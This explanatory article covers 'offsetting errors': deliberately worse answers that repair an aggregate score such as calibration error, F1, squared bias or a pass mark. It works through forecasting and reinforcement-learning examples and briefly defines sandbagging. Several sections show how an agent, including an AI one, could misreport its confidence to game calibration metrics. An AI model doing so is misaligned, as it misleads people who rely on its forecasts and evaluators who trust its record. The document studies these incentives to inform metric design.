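# AI agents that make later errors to offset earlier ones in an aggregate score

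## What is an offsetting error?

An offsetting error is an answer that an agent gives even though it believes another available answer is better, because the worse answer improves its overall score given its earlier results. The agent may be a person or an AI system. The incentive arises because some evaluations combine many results into one number in a way that lets a mistake in one direction cancel an earlier mistake in the other. The clearest cases come from probability forecasting, where evaluators check whether events that a forecaster gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

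In *Calibration tools & perverse incentives*, a post on the blog Minding Our Way, AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes his own temptation to make offsetting errors. He kept a personal prediction book and played a phone game that trains players to put numbers on their confidence. If only half of his 80% predictions had come true, he felt an urge to be more careful about what he put at 80%, which he welcomed. He also felt an urge to record something he thought more than 90% likely as 80%, so that the 80% group would look accurate. He tried to suppress this second urge, but suspected that he missed it far more often than he caught it.

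In a hypothetical example of an offsetting error, a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance, but only five happen, three fewer than expected. The forecaster is then certain that fifteen other events will happen, and all of them do. Entering these at 100% would leave the 80% group at 5 of 10. The forecaster enters them at 80% instead, which adds fifteen successes to the group when only twelve would be expected. The three extra successes offset the earlier shortfall and bring the group to 20 of 25, exactly 80%.

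People who rely on those fifteen forecasts are told of a one-in-five risk that the forecaster knows does not exist. The finished graph will also lead readers to conclude that the forecaster's 80% forecasts are reliable, although they were no better than a coin toss on the ten events that were really in doubt.

### Records, scores and calibration

An agent's record is all the answers, outcomes and scores it has accumulated so far in an evaluation. In the example above, the record begins as ten entries at 80% with five successes. The aggregate score is the single number an evaluator computes from the whole record, as a teacher averages a term's quizzes into one mark.

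Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Plotting observed frequency against stated probability gives a calibration curve, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Calibration by itself is a limited virtue because, as Dawid points out, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is also well calibrated, even though those forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

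Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the curve into a number. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into groups with the same stated value, takes the gap between that value and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (forecasts in group ÷ all forecasts) × |observed frequency − stated probability|

If five of ten forecasts at 80% come true and six of ten at 60% do, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.15. When stated values vary continuously, evaluators group nearby values into bins and use each bin's average forecast. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses bins of equal width and notes that the result depends on the number of bins. It also notes that when most answers are right, a model that always states high confidence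 can get a deceptively low error.

The Brier score applies to each forecast separately. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score at the US Weather Bureau. His original formula adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", which gives exactly twice these figures. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier worried about forecasters who responded to a scoring system by "hedging" or "playing the system", and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

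A score with that property is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they really hold. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports x, the expected score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the term p(1 − p), and (x − p)² is smallest at x = p, so reporting the true belief gives the lowest expected penalty. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.25 from reporting 70%. If the penalty is instead the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same person expects 0.48 from reporting 60% and only 0.40 from reporting 100%. Exaggerating then lowers the expected penalty even on the first forecast, when there is no earlier error to offset, so this kind of misreport is not an offsetting error.

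With these definitions the price of the repair is easy to read off. A certain event costs nothing in Brier score when the forecaster enters it at 100%, and (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 at 80%. Over all 25 forecasts:

| Label on the fifteen certain events | Successes in the 80% group | ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as believed | 5 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.136 |
| 80%, to mend the graph | 20 of 25 | 0 | 0.160 |

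The calibration error vanishes while the forecasts get worse. Smaller misstatements add less to the Brier total. Suppose the spare events have a 90% chance, which is closer to what Soares had in mind. Entering one at 80% then reduces the shortfall by 0.1 on average, so the forecaster needs about thirty of them. Each adds just 0.01 to the expected Brier total, so the whole repair adds 0.3 instead of 0.6. A forecaster with plenty of questions left can therefore correct a bad calibration record with small misstatements.

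The Brier score and ECE can favour different forecasters even without any gaming. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared language models on 965 forecasting questions. The model trained on the Brier score got the best Brier score, while one trained on a logarithmic score got the lowest ECE.

### What an offsetting error needs

An agent can make an offsetting error only if errors can cancel in the aggregate score, the agent knows or can infer its record, and it is trying to improve that score.

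*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark for AI agents, shows what happens when agents have everything they need to offset errors except a score in which errors cancel. The agents forecast 330 real events from January to March 2026 while a simulation gives them the news day by day. They can open a file that lists their latest forecast for each question and, once the question has resolved, the true answer. In one version, they also start each session with a summary of their recent results and cumulative accuracy. The standard instructions tell them to maximise their score, which gives them a motive to make up for earlier errors. Some also have serious errors to make up for. When GPT 5.5's final top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 0.5 in 27.4% of cases.

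But Goel and colleagues use a variant of the Brier score, which they prove to be proper. They score each question separately and then average or add up the scores. No forecast in March can change the penalty for an overconfident forecast in January, and an agent that understates its confidence in a sure outcome only loses points. If the benchmark ranked agents by ECE, the same agents with the same information would have a reason to misreport their confidence. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) examine such incentives formally in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, and Qiao and Zhao (2025) describe a forecaster who can "patch up" earlier miscalibration in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*.

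An agent can know its record without being shown a score. Soares's game graphed his record for him, but anyone who writes down their predictions can count their misses, and an agent that reads the news can work out which of its old forecasts failed. A forecaster who learns no outcomes until the end doesn't know of any specific misses to make up for.

Soares writes on Minding Our Way that a player who cares about the game's accuracy score should keep answering as well as possible, whatever the calibration graph looks like. Players are tempted to make offsetting errors only when they want a better graph, and they can do so without a worked-out plan. Soares found himself making such errors when he played without paying attention, because he liked to see the points line up.

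### Behaviour that looks similar

Honest recalibration is the easiest practice to confuse with an offsetting error, because it starts from the same record and often moves the numbers the same way. A forecaster who sees that only half of the events they rated 80% likely happened may decide to give a lower number to events that feel that likely. Soares gives the example of relabeling them as about 60%, though he would wait for more than the thirty questions behind his graph. In 1950, Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with what followed and similarly concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

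The recalibrating forecaster writes 60% and believes it, while the offsetting forecaster writes 80% but still believes the event is certain. If the ten old forecasts were deleted from the score but both forecasters still remembered them, the recalibrating forecaster would still write 60%, because the lesson from the old misses still applies. The offsetting forecaster would go back to 100%. Recalibration also leaves the 80% group at 5 of 10, so that group's contribution to the ECE shrinks only as other forecasts accumulate, from 0.12 after 25 forecasts to 0.03 after 100.

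Dawid raises a difficulty about recalibration. Someone who forecasts day by day has already seen the earlier outcomes when choosing today's probability. If that probability reflects everything the forecaster knows, the record gives no reason to change it. Dawid proves that a forecaster who strictly obeys the laws of probability must expect to be well calibrated, however bad the record looks. Recalibrating therefore means admitting that the first number was not fully considered, so the belief that counts in the definition is the forecaster's view after learning from the record, not the first hunch. Dawid treats separately the forecaster who tries to "cheat" by quoting probabilities other than his true assessments to look better calibrated, an idea he credits to the statistician Morris DeGroot.

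Recalibration is a kind of ordinary learning in which an agent uses past errors to improve its next answer. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts sales forecasts for holidays and other events. Once the real figures arrive, the system compares them with its forecast and stores a note on how large the effect was and, if the adjustment made the forecast worse, what the adjustment should have been. The agent looks up these notes before its next revision. Its answers depend heavily on its record, but this is not suspect, because each change aims at a more accurate forecast. Liao and colleagues also measure accuracy by the average size of the misses, so a forecast that is too high this spring could not offset one that was too low last spring.

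Sandbagging also involves deliberately giving worse answers, but for the opposite purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines it as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations. A sandbagging model lowers its score to look less able than it is, perhaps to avoid restrictions, whereas an agent that makes offsetting errors raises its score to look better. Both depend on being able to identify the better answer. A model cannot reliably avoid correct answers that it cannot identify, and a forecaster cannot offset earlier errors with deliberately worse forecasts on certain events unless it can tell which events are certain.

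### When compensation is the point

Sometimes the user wants later results to make up for earlier ones. A traveller with $700 for a week who spends $130 on Monday should spend less on Tuesday. Tuesday's cheaper dinner may be worse, but it helps keep the week's total within budget. But readers use a calibration score to judge how far to trust the next forecast, and making later errors to offset earlier ones makes the score unreliable for that purpose.

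Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi (2026) study the general budget case in *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*. An agent acts over T rounds, and its total consumption of each resource may not exceed ρT, where ρ is the allowance per round. Some actions have negative consumption, as when a retailer reorders stock. The agent may exceed ρ in one round if the budget has not run out and other rounds make up the difference. However, excess consumption of one resource cannot be offset by lower consumption of another. Chiefari and colleagues warn that an algorithm that weighs all resources in one sum may choose an action that drains a scarce resource because it restores plenty of another, and they design their method to prevent this.

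*Online Convex Optimization in Changing Environments and its Application to Resource Allocation* (2020) lets a budget hold on average, but for failure rates it recommends adding up only the violations. Suppose a factory with a limit of two faulty parts a day ships five on Monday and none on Tuesday. Netting the two days gives an excess of one, because Monday was three over the limit and Tuesday was two under. Counting only violations gives three, the number of faulty parts customers received beyond the daily limit.

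## Which ways of combining scores make the past matter?

A metric is additive if it is a sum or fixed-weight average of per-item terms, each of which depends only on that item's answer and outcome. Mean accuracy and the mean Brier score are additive. So is a count of the faulty parts a factory ships. If the factory shipped five on Monday, nothing it does on Tuesday can lower that total. Under an additive metric, the best answer to an item does not depend on the agent's record, provided that the answer does not change the items that follow. Under many other metrics, it can depend on the record, so two agents with identical beliefs about a question but different records can have reason to answer it differently.

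### The additivity condition

Let sᵢ be the score on item i and wᵢ a positive weight that the evaluator fixes in advance, so that the aggregate score is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_T s_T. When an agent reaches item t, it expects

aggregate = (weighted scores so far) + w_t × (expected score on item t) + (expected weighted scores on later items)

The answer to item t changes only the middle term, so the best answer is the one with the best expected score on that item, whatever the record.

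The record can still change what the agent believes, as when a forecaster honestly recalibrates. An additive score also doesn't guarantee honest answers. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is additive, but it rewards exaggeration whatever the agent's record.

The proviso about later items also matters. If right answers in a quiz lead to harder questions, a student might score higher by missing an early question on purpose, even if the total is just the sum of the marks. But the student does this to get easier questions later, and the marks already won or lost don't affect the choice.

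The proof breaks down when the evaluator puts the total through a further formula, G. An agent with R points that earns s more improves its result by

G(R + s) − G(R)

This gain is the same at every R if G is a straight line, but it depends on R, and therefore on the record, if G bends or has a step in it. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) train agents that pursue several goals at once and reward them at each step with exactly this gain, so that the rewards add up to G of the final total. They point out that with a linear formula, the reward no longer depends on what the agent has accumulated.

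The past has no influence when scores are simply added, and the same is true of a few curved formulas. If G is exponential, G(R + s) equals G(R) × G(s), so the record R multiplies the value of every option by the same factor and cannot change which is best. The entropic risk measure, a formula for aversion to bad outcomes, has this property. It averages exp(βz) over the possible total costs z, takes the logarithm and divides by β. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent minimising this measure for a plain sum of costs can ignore its history. If the objective is not a plain sum, the agent generally needs its history.

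### Squared bias

The accumulated imbalance, written A, is the running sum of forecast minus outcome. A forecaster who says 70% before a wet day and 60% before a dry one has an A of −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3, so the forecasts have overstated the number of wet days by 0.3.

A is itself a sum of per-item terms. If the evaluator wanted A to be as low as possible, the forecaster would say 0% every day, whatever the record. The past matters because the evaluator wants A to be close to zero, so that an overstatement can cancel an understatement. Suppose the final penalty is A². In the last round, a forecaster who believes that rain has probability p and reports x expects a penalty of

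p(A + x − 1)² + (1 − p)(A + x)² = p(1 − p) + (A + x − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and the other term is zero at x = p − A. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% and has an A of 0.3 should therefore report 50%. If p − A is below 0 or above 1, the best report is 0 or 1, whichever is closer. When A is zero, the best report is p, so an evaluator who tested this penalty only in that case would see no reason to misreport.

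The expected penalties show what the forecaster gives up:

| Report, when the forecaster believes 80% and A is 0.3 | Expected squared bias | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Taking the absolute size of A instead of its square changes the best report to 70%, which is still below what the forecaster believes.

The distortion can be much larger over a whole sequence. Suppose every day has an 80% chance of rain, and a forecaster who knows this applies the rule p − A each day. The first forecast is 80%. If that day is wet, A becomes −0.2 and the next forecast is 100%. If it is dry, A becomes 0.8 and the next forecast is 0%. From the second day on, the forecaster always predicts a repeat of the previous day's weather. A always equals the first forecast minus the latest outcome, because the errors in between cancel. After ten days the expected squared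 bias is 0.16, compared with 1.6 for an honest forecaster who says 80% every day. Yet the expected Brier score on each day after the first is 0.32, twice the honest forecaster's 0.16.

### F1

Evaluators often use F1 to measure how well a system finds something rare, such as the few articles in a library that deserve a certain label. The system flags some items and leaves the rest. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of deserving items that the system flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

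F1 = 2tp ÷ (2tp + fp + fn)

Here tp is the number of correct flags (true positives), fp the number of false alarms (false positives) and fn the number of misses (false negatives). A system that flags 100 items, 90 of them correctly, and misses 10 others has an F1 of 180 ÷ 200 = 0.9. Items that the system correctly leaves unflagged are not counted in the formula.

The bottom of the F1 fraction equals the number of flags plus the number of deserving items, so each new flag adds 1 to it, whether the flag is right or wrong. A correct flag also adds 2 to the top, so a flag adds 2p to the top on average, where p is the probability that the item deserves it. On a long record, another flag raises F1 on average when 2p is greater than the current F1. An agent that wants the best F1 should therefore flag an item when p exceeds half the current F1. This threshold is 45% at an F1 of 0.9 and 20% at an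 F1 of 0.4.

An item with a 30% chance of being positive lies between these thresholds. If it is the last item and follows 90 correct flags, 10 false alarms and 10 misses, flagging it lowers the expected F1 from 0.8987 to 0.8972. If it follows 40 correct flags, 60 false alarms and 60 misses, flagging it raises the expected F1 from 0.3994 to 0.4004. If the score were accuracy, the agent would not flag the item in either case, because accuracy's threshold is always 50%.

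*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the corresponding result for a system that labels a whole batch at once. If the system's probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold is half the best F1 it can achieve. An item's label therefore depends on the other items in the batch. The system should flag an item with a 10% chance of being positive if it is the most likely positive in its batch, but not if the batch also contains a large number of items at 50%, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3. A system that cannot tell the items apart should flag all of them.

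*Online F-Measure Optimization*, by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, points out that when items arrive one at a time, the best next decision depends on the entire history. Their algorithm recomputes half the current F1 after every item and uses it as the next threshold. They prove that both the threshold and the score converge to their best values, so the influence of early luck fades as the record grows. *A General Online Algorithm for Optimizing Complex Performance Metrics*, by Kotłowski, Wydmuch and colleagues (2024), extends the approach to a wide family of metrics. For each item, their method calculates how much another false alarm or miss would lower the score given the current counts, then chooses the label with the best expected result. If the metric splits into per-item terms, the decision depends only on the item's label probabilities.

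A flag is not a statement of belief, so a system that lowers its threshold is not necessarily misreporting anything. Whether the extra flag is an offsetting error depends on what the flag is used for. Lipton and colleagues mention that researchers have used F1 to evaluate systems that classify tumours as benign or malignant. A needless operation harms a patient just as much whether or not the system did badly on earlier patients. If the agent knows that leaving a tumour unflagged would be better for the patient, but flags it to raise F1, it makes an offsetting error.

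### A pass mark

A pass mark reduces a total score to pass or fail. Suppose an agent on its last question can take a sure 5 points or try for 20 points with a 20% chance of success and nothing otherwise. The attempt is worth 4 points on average, so an agent maximizing its expected score should take the sure 5.

An agent 15 points short of the pass mark will fail if it takes the safe option. Gambling gives it a 20% chance of passing, so it should gamble. An agent 5 points short is certain to pass with the safe option, and gambling would cut its chance to 20%. An agent that has already passed, or is more than 20 points short, has no reason to prefer either option.

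Under a pass mark, unlike under squared bias, an extra point never hurts, so if every option had a certain result, the agent could always take the one with the most points. The record matters because the options differ in risk, and how much risk the agent should accept depends on how far it is from the mark.

The number of questions left also matters. With three such questions to go, an agent 15 points short is certain to pass if it takes the safe option each time. With two to go, taking the safe option both times is not enough to pass. If the agent gambles on the first question, and on the second if the first gamble fails, it passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%.

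### Paying a running average at every step

An evaluator can also make early items count for more without giving an agent any reason to offset them. Suppose the evaluator pays the agent its average score so far after every item, and the agent wants the largest total payment. The score on item i makes up 1/i of the average when it first appears, 1/(i + 1) of the next average, and so on to the end. Over T items its total weight is

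wᵢ = 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/T

Over ten items, the first has a weight of 2.93, the second 1.93, the fifth 0.85 and the last 0.1. The first three items account for 63% of the total weight.

These weights are lopsided, but they do not depend on how well the agent does, so the metric is still additive. A bad first score affects the aggregate 29 times as much as an equally bad last one, and the agent cannot reduce that effect by deliberately doing worse on a later item. The scheme does distort effort, because an agent with limited time will spend most of it on the early items and hurry through the last ones, regardless of how its early answers turned out.

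### Nonlinear goals in reinforcement learning

Researchers have reached a similar result in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. They usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state, and perhaps the time, while a history-dependent policy can also depend on anything that happened before.

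The usual objective is the expected total reward. Up to a constant factor, the total for one run is r·d, where d lists the share of the run that the agent spends in each state and r lists the reward for being there. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, give a one-line argument that the number of runs makes no difference to this objective:

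E[r·d] = r·E[d]

If the objective is linear in the shares, only their averages matter, and a Markovian policy can match the average shares of any history-dependent policy. If the objective is a nonlinear function F of the shares d, the average of F(d) over separate runs generally differs from F of the average shares. The best policy for infinitely many runs may then do badly when only a few runs count, and the best policy for those few may have to depend on history. The possible loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of runs, so the problem is most serious when the evaluator judges the agent on a single run.

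*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms, with just enough steps to see all of both. Its goal is to spread its visits as evenly as possible. If it looks only at its current position, it has to choose a room at random each time it is in the middle. Its visits are then perfectly even when averaged over many runs, but in half of those runs it explores one room twice and misses the other. An agent that remembers the first room goes to the other one and succeeds every time. The paper proves that there is always a deterministic, history-dependent policy that is optimal for a single run. Markovian policies, which use only the current state, do worse wherever the best of them has to choose at random.

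The best history-dependent policy can be hard to find. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. Their proof uses an objective much like squared bias. The agent considers numbers one at a time, decides whether to add each to a sum, and receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between the sum and a target. To get a penalty of zero, it must find numbers that add up exactly to the target. A forecaster in the last round has a far easier task because it only needs to subtract A from p, which requires no search.

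Approximate planning gets much of the benefit of taking the past into account. Santos and colleagues compared the best policy for infinitely many runs with a search algorithm that simulates possible futures from the current state and history. The search scored better in eight of nine settings and tied in the other. In an exploration task on a simulated frozen lake, for instance, the search's penalty was 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the policy.

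These tests used small simulated worlds, and the designers wanted the agents' behavior to depend on history. An explorer that has already seen the left room should go right. But the same mathematics applies to a forecaster who has overstated the chance of rain and now understates it to compensate. An algorithm that is good at balancing visits will also be good at balancing errors if the objective rewards that.

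### Adding the record to the agent's state

Standard learning methods assume that the best action depends only on the current state. When the objective breaks this assumption, the usual remedy is to add a record of past rewards to the state. Vamplew and Foale (2026) illustrate this with a two-step example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. The agent collects two kinds of reward, and its final score is the smaller of the two totals. In the first step, it receives 4 of one kind or 4 of the other, with equal chance. In the second step, it chooses one kind and receives 4 of it. An agent that knows which kind it already has picks the other and always scores 4. An agent without that knowledge picks the same kind half the time, which scores 0, so it averages 2.

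The most direct version of the remedy stores the entire history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. A summary is often enough. Santos and colleagues prove that a running tally of states and actions preserves the best policy in their setting. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) tracks the rewards so far with a single running number, which it calls the agent's "stock". *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which the extra information stays the same size however long the run.

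For the metrics above, the summary is very small. The agent needs only the number of items left and either A for a squared-bias penalty, its points so far for a pass mark, or the current numerator and denominator for F1.

Such a summary makes offsetting much easier to learn. Without it, a forecaster in training meets the same 80% question many times and finds that a low report sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, with no visible reason for the difference, so the best it can learn is a compromise. Once A is part of the state, the forecaster can learn a simple rule, which is to report a lower probability when A is positive and a higher one when A is negative. Ordinary training methods can find this rule because it is the best response to the current state, which now includes A.

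The step-by-step rewards that Kim and colleagues use would make the lesson even clearer to the agent. Earlier methods rewarded the agent only at the end of a run, so it had to work out which of its many actions helped. If the evaluator subtracts each change in A² from the reward as it happens, the forecaster with an A of 0.3 expects an immediate penalty of 0.16 for the honest 80% and only 0.07 for the false 50%.

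The designer does not have to supply the tally. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) trained agents to summarize their own history and act on the summary, using only reward to learn what the summary should contain. In five test environments, their method compared well with two others that learn a summary by predicting future observations. An agent with a memory could similarly learn to track A from the forecasts and outcomes it sees, if tracking A raised its reward.

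Vamplew and Foale stress that an agent trained to act on its past rewards must go on receiving them after training ends, even if it no longer learns anything. They add a safe option, which gives 3 of each kind of reward, to their example. An agent that can see its rewards should ignore this option because it can always score 4, but one that cannot see them should take it, since 3 is better than an average of 2.

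### Common metrics compared

The table assumes that an agent's answers do not change later items and that the agent wants the best final value of the metric.

| Metric | Does the past matter? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | No | Each answer adds a fixed amount if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. |
| Mean Brier score | No | Each forecast has its own penalty, which is lowest on average for the true belief. |
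| Mean signed error, with zero as the target | Yes | A forecast that is too low cancels one that was too high. |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Yes | Forecasts with the same stated value share one gap, so extra successes can fill an earlier shortfall. |
| F1 | Yes | The threshold for flagging an item rises and falls with the current score. |
| Ratio of mean to spread, such as the Sharpe ratio in finance | Yes | A new result changes both the mean and the spread, by amounts that depend on the earlier results. |
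| Pass mark | Yes | Extra points have value only if they carry the total over the line. |
| Rank | Yes | Extra points have value only if they change the agent's place, so one that is behind may do best to gamble. |

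## How can a false forecast repair a calibration record?

Even a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event can lower their calibration error by giving a false probability for an event whose outcome is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with a repeating sequence of three events. The first is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always happens. The forecaster knows this pattern beforehand and sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

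In each block, an honest forecaster gives probabilities of 50%, 0% and 100%. The 0% and 100% forecasts cause no calibration error, but a fair coin rarely comes up heads exactly half the time. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads differs from 50 by about 4 on average. This gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.013 over all 300 forecasts, even though the forecaster gave the right probability every time.

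The strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coin. If it lands heads, the forecaster says 50% for the event that cannot happen. If it lands tails, the forecaster correctly says 0% for that event but 50% for the one that is sure to happen. Each block therefore adds two forecasts to the 50% group, and exactly one of the two events happens. After 100 blocks, 100 of the 200 events in the group have happened. The forecaster correctly gives the other certain events 0% or 100%, so the ECE is exactly zero however the coins fall.

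Heads moves the accumulated imbalance A to −0.5, and the false 50% forecast moves it back to zero. Each false forecast adds 0.25 to the Brier loss. The honest forecaster's total loss is 25, all from the coins, while the strategic forecaster's 100 false forecasts raise its own total to 50.

### Why waiting makes the repair cheaper

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) arranges the same kinds of events in three long blocks: coin tosses, then events that never happen, then events that always happen. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) had described nearly the same sequence and called the forecaster's trick a "cover-up".

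Suppose that 54 of 100 tosses land heads, so the 50% group has four successes too many. Each false 50% forecast on an impossible event adds half an expected success and no actual one, so eight of them bring the group to 54 successes in 108 forecasts. If only 46 tosses land heads, the forecaster tells the truth throughout the second block and then says 50% for eight events in the third block, all of which happen. This also gives 54 successes in 108 forecasts. Even if all 100 tosses land heads, the 100 impossible events are just enough to bring the group back to 50%.

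| Strategy over 300 events | False forecasts | Successes missing or in excess at 50% | Total Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, in either order | 0 | about 4 | 25 |
| Strategic, blocks of three | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Strategic, three long blocks | about 8 | 0 | about 27 |

With blocks of three, the forecaster corrects for each toss immediately, although most heads and tails would have cancelled each other anyway. With long blocks, the forecaster waits until the tosses are over and corrects only for the remaining imbalance. Waiting could also reduce the number of false forecasts needed with blocks of three, but the forecaster might then run out of events whose outcomes are certain before the record is repaired.

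### Which measures reward the false forecast?

A measure is truthful if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true probabilities. The truthfulness gap is the difference between a truthful forecaster's penalty and the best strategic forecaster's. Theorists usually add up the errors instead of averaging them, which makes the gap about 4 in the example above. This summed gap grows with the square root of the number of events, T, so it doubles when T quadruples.

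The gap can be far larger for ECE. Suppose each of the 100 coins has a slightly different probability of heads, between 49% and 51%. The honest forecaster states 100 different values, so each forecast is in its own group, where the observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Every group is therefore off by about 0.5, and the total error is about 50. The strategic forecaster says 50% for every coin, repairs each toss as before and still has no error. If the evaluator used a bin wide enough to hold all the coins, the honest forecaster's error would fall back to about 4.

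Haghtalab and colleagues examined the existing calibration measures and found a large gap in every one. The table gives total penalties on sequences chosen to expose the gap.

| Measure | What it penalises | Strategic penalty | Honest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | The difference between stated probability and observed frequency at each stated value | 0 | proportional to T |
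| Maximum swap regret | The most that a user could have gained by reading each stated value as some other value | 0 | proportional to T |
| Smooth calibration error | Errors at each stated value, with nearby values partly pooled | 0 | proportional to √T |
| Distance from calibration | The smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated | 0 | proportional to √T |
| Interval calibration error | Errors within ranges of stated values, plus a charge for wide ranges | 0 | proportional to √T |
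| Laplace-kernel calibration error | Much the same as smooth calibration error, with a different rule for pooling | 0 | proportional to √T |
| U-calibration error | The most that a user could have gained by acting on one fixed probability throughout | at most a constant | proportional to √T |

Haghtalab and colleagues used a different sequence for U-calibration error, in which the forecaster prepares the repair in advance. The first half of the events are fair coin tosses and the second half are certain to happen. A forecaster who says 50% for the tosses and sees too many heads can't correct the excess, because every later event is another success. The strategic forecaster therefore falsely says 62.5% for the tosses, so that there will almost certainly be too few heads, which later successes can correct. In 100 tosses, about 50 land heads, which is about 12.5 fewer than the forecasts imply.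 Each forecast of 62.5% for a certain event then reduces the shortfall by 0.375, so after about 33 of them the shortfall is gone and the forecaster can switch to 100%.

All the measures in the table are complete and sound. A complete measure gives accurate forecasts an average penalty that approaches zero as the record grows, and a sound one gives inaccurate forecasts a substantial penalty. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete. Someone who forecasts 50% for every toss of a fair coin is making the best possible forecasts but still receives a penalty of 0.25 on each toss. A Brier total therefore mixes the forecaster's mistakes with the unpredictability of the events, and evaluators use calibration measures partly to separate the two.

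### Smooth calibration error and ordinary events

Expected calibration error (ECE) scores forecasts of 50% and 51% separately, just as it does forecasts of 10% and 90%. Suppose that ten events forecast at 50% all happen and ten forecast at 51% all don't. The total error is 5 + 5.1 = 10.1, although a reader who treats the two forecasts as roughly equal would see that ten of the twenty events happened, as expected.

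Sham Kakade and Dean Foster's smooth calibration error avoids this sharp separation. The evaluator gives each stated probability a weight between −1 and 1. The weights of two stated probabilities may differ by no more than the probabilities themselves, so the weights for 50% and 51% may be at most 0.01 apart. The evaluator multiplies each outcome minus its forecast by the weight for that forecast and adds up the results. The smooth calibration error is the largest total that any permitted set of weights can produce:

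smCE = max over f of Σ f(xₜ)(yₜ − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the forecast, yₜ is the outcome (1 or 0) and f gives the weights. In the example, the errors at 50% and 51% have opposite signs and nearly equal weights, so they almost cancel. The smooth calibration error is 0.15.

Smoothing does not prevent a forecaster from covering up earlier errors with later ones. In the three-event sequence, the honest forecaster still has an error of about 4 and the strategic one has zero. But that sequence is artificial, since few forecasters face events whose outcomes are certain two thirds of the time, and Qiao and Valiant concede that their own version looks somewhat contrived.

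A theorem by Haghtalab and colleagues answers this objection by showing that no event has to be certain. It applies to every sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, for instance between 5% and 95%. For these sequences, the honest forecaster's smooth calibration error grows at least as fast as √T. A strategic forecaster who knows the probabilities in advance can keep the error to the order of (log T)^1.5, which grows far more slowly.

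The strategy divides the events into two halves and compares their average probabilities. Suppose there are 1,000 events, each with a 30% chance in the first half and a 70% chance in the second. The forecaster says 40% every time. About 150 of the first 500 events happen, 50 fewer than the forecasts imply. In the second half, this shortfall shrinks by an average of 0.3 per event, so the record balances after about 167 more events. The forecaster then repeats the procedure on the remaining events.

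If the two halves are alike, the forecaster must use its record to choose the second forecast. Suppose all 1,000 events are tosses of a fair coin, and the forecaster says 50% for the first 500 and sees 261 heads, 11 more than forecast. Haghtalab and colleagues' formula then sets the next forecast at about 60.5%, which is high enough to offset the excess, with a margin to make sure it disappears in time. Each toss reduces the excess by about 0.105 on average, so the repair takes about 105 tosses. The smooth calibration error for these 605 tosses is at most about 2.2, whereas honest forecasts would probably have left it near 11.

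The repair adds only about 1.2 to an expected Brier loss of roughly 151, because each forecast is off by ten percentage points. It would roughly double ECE, which counts the excess at 50% and the new shortfall at 60.5% separately. The strategy works under the smooth measure because that measure pools the two.

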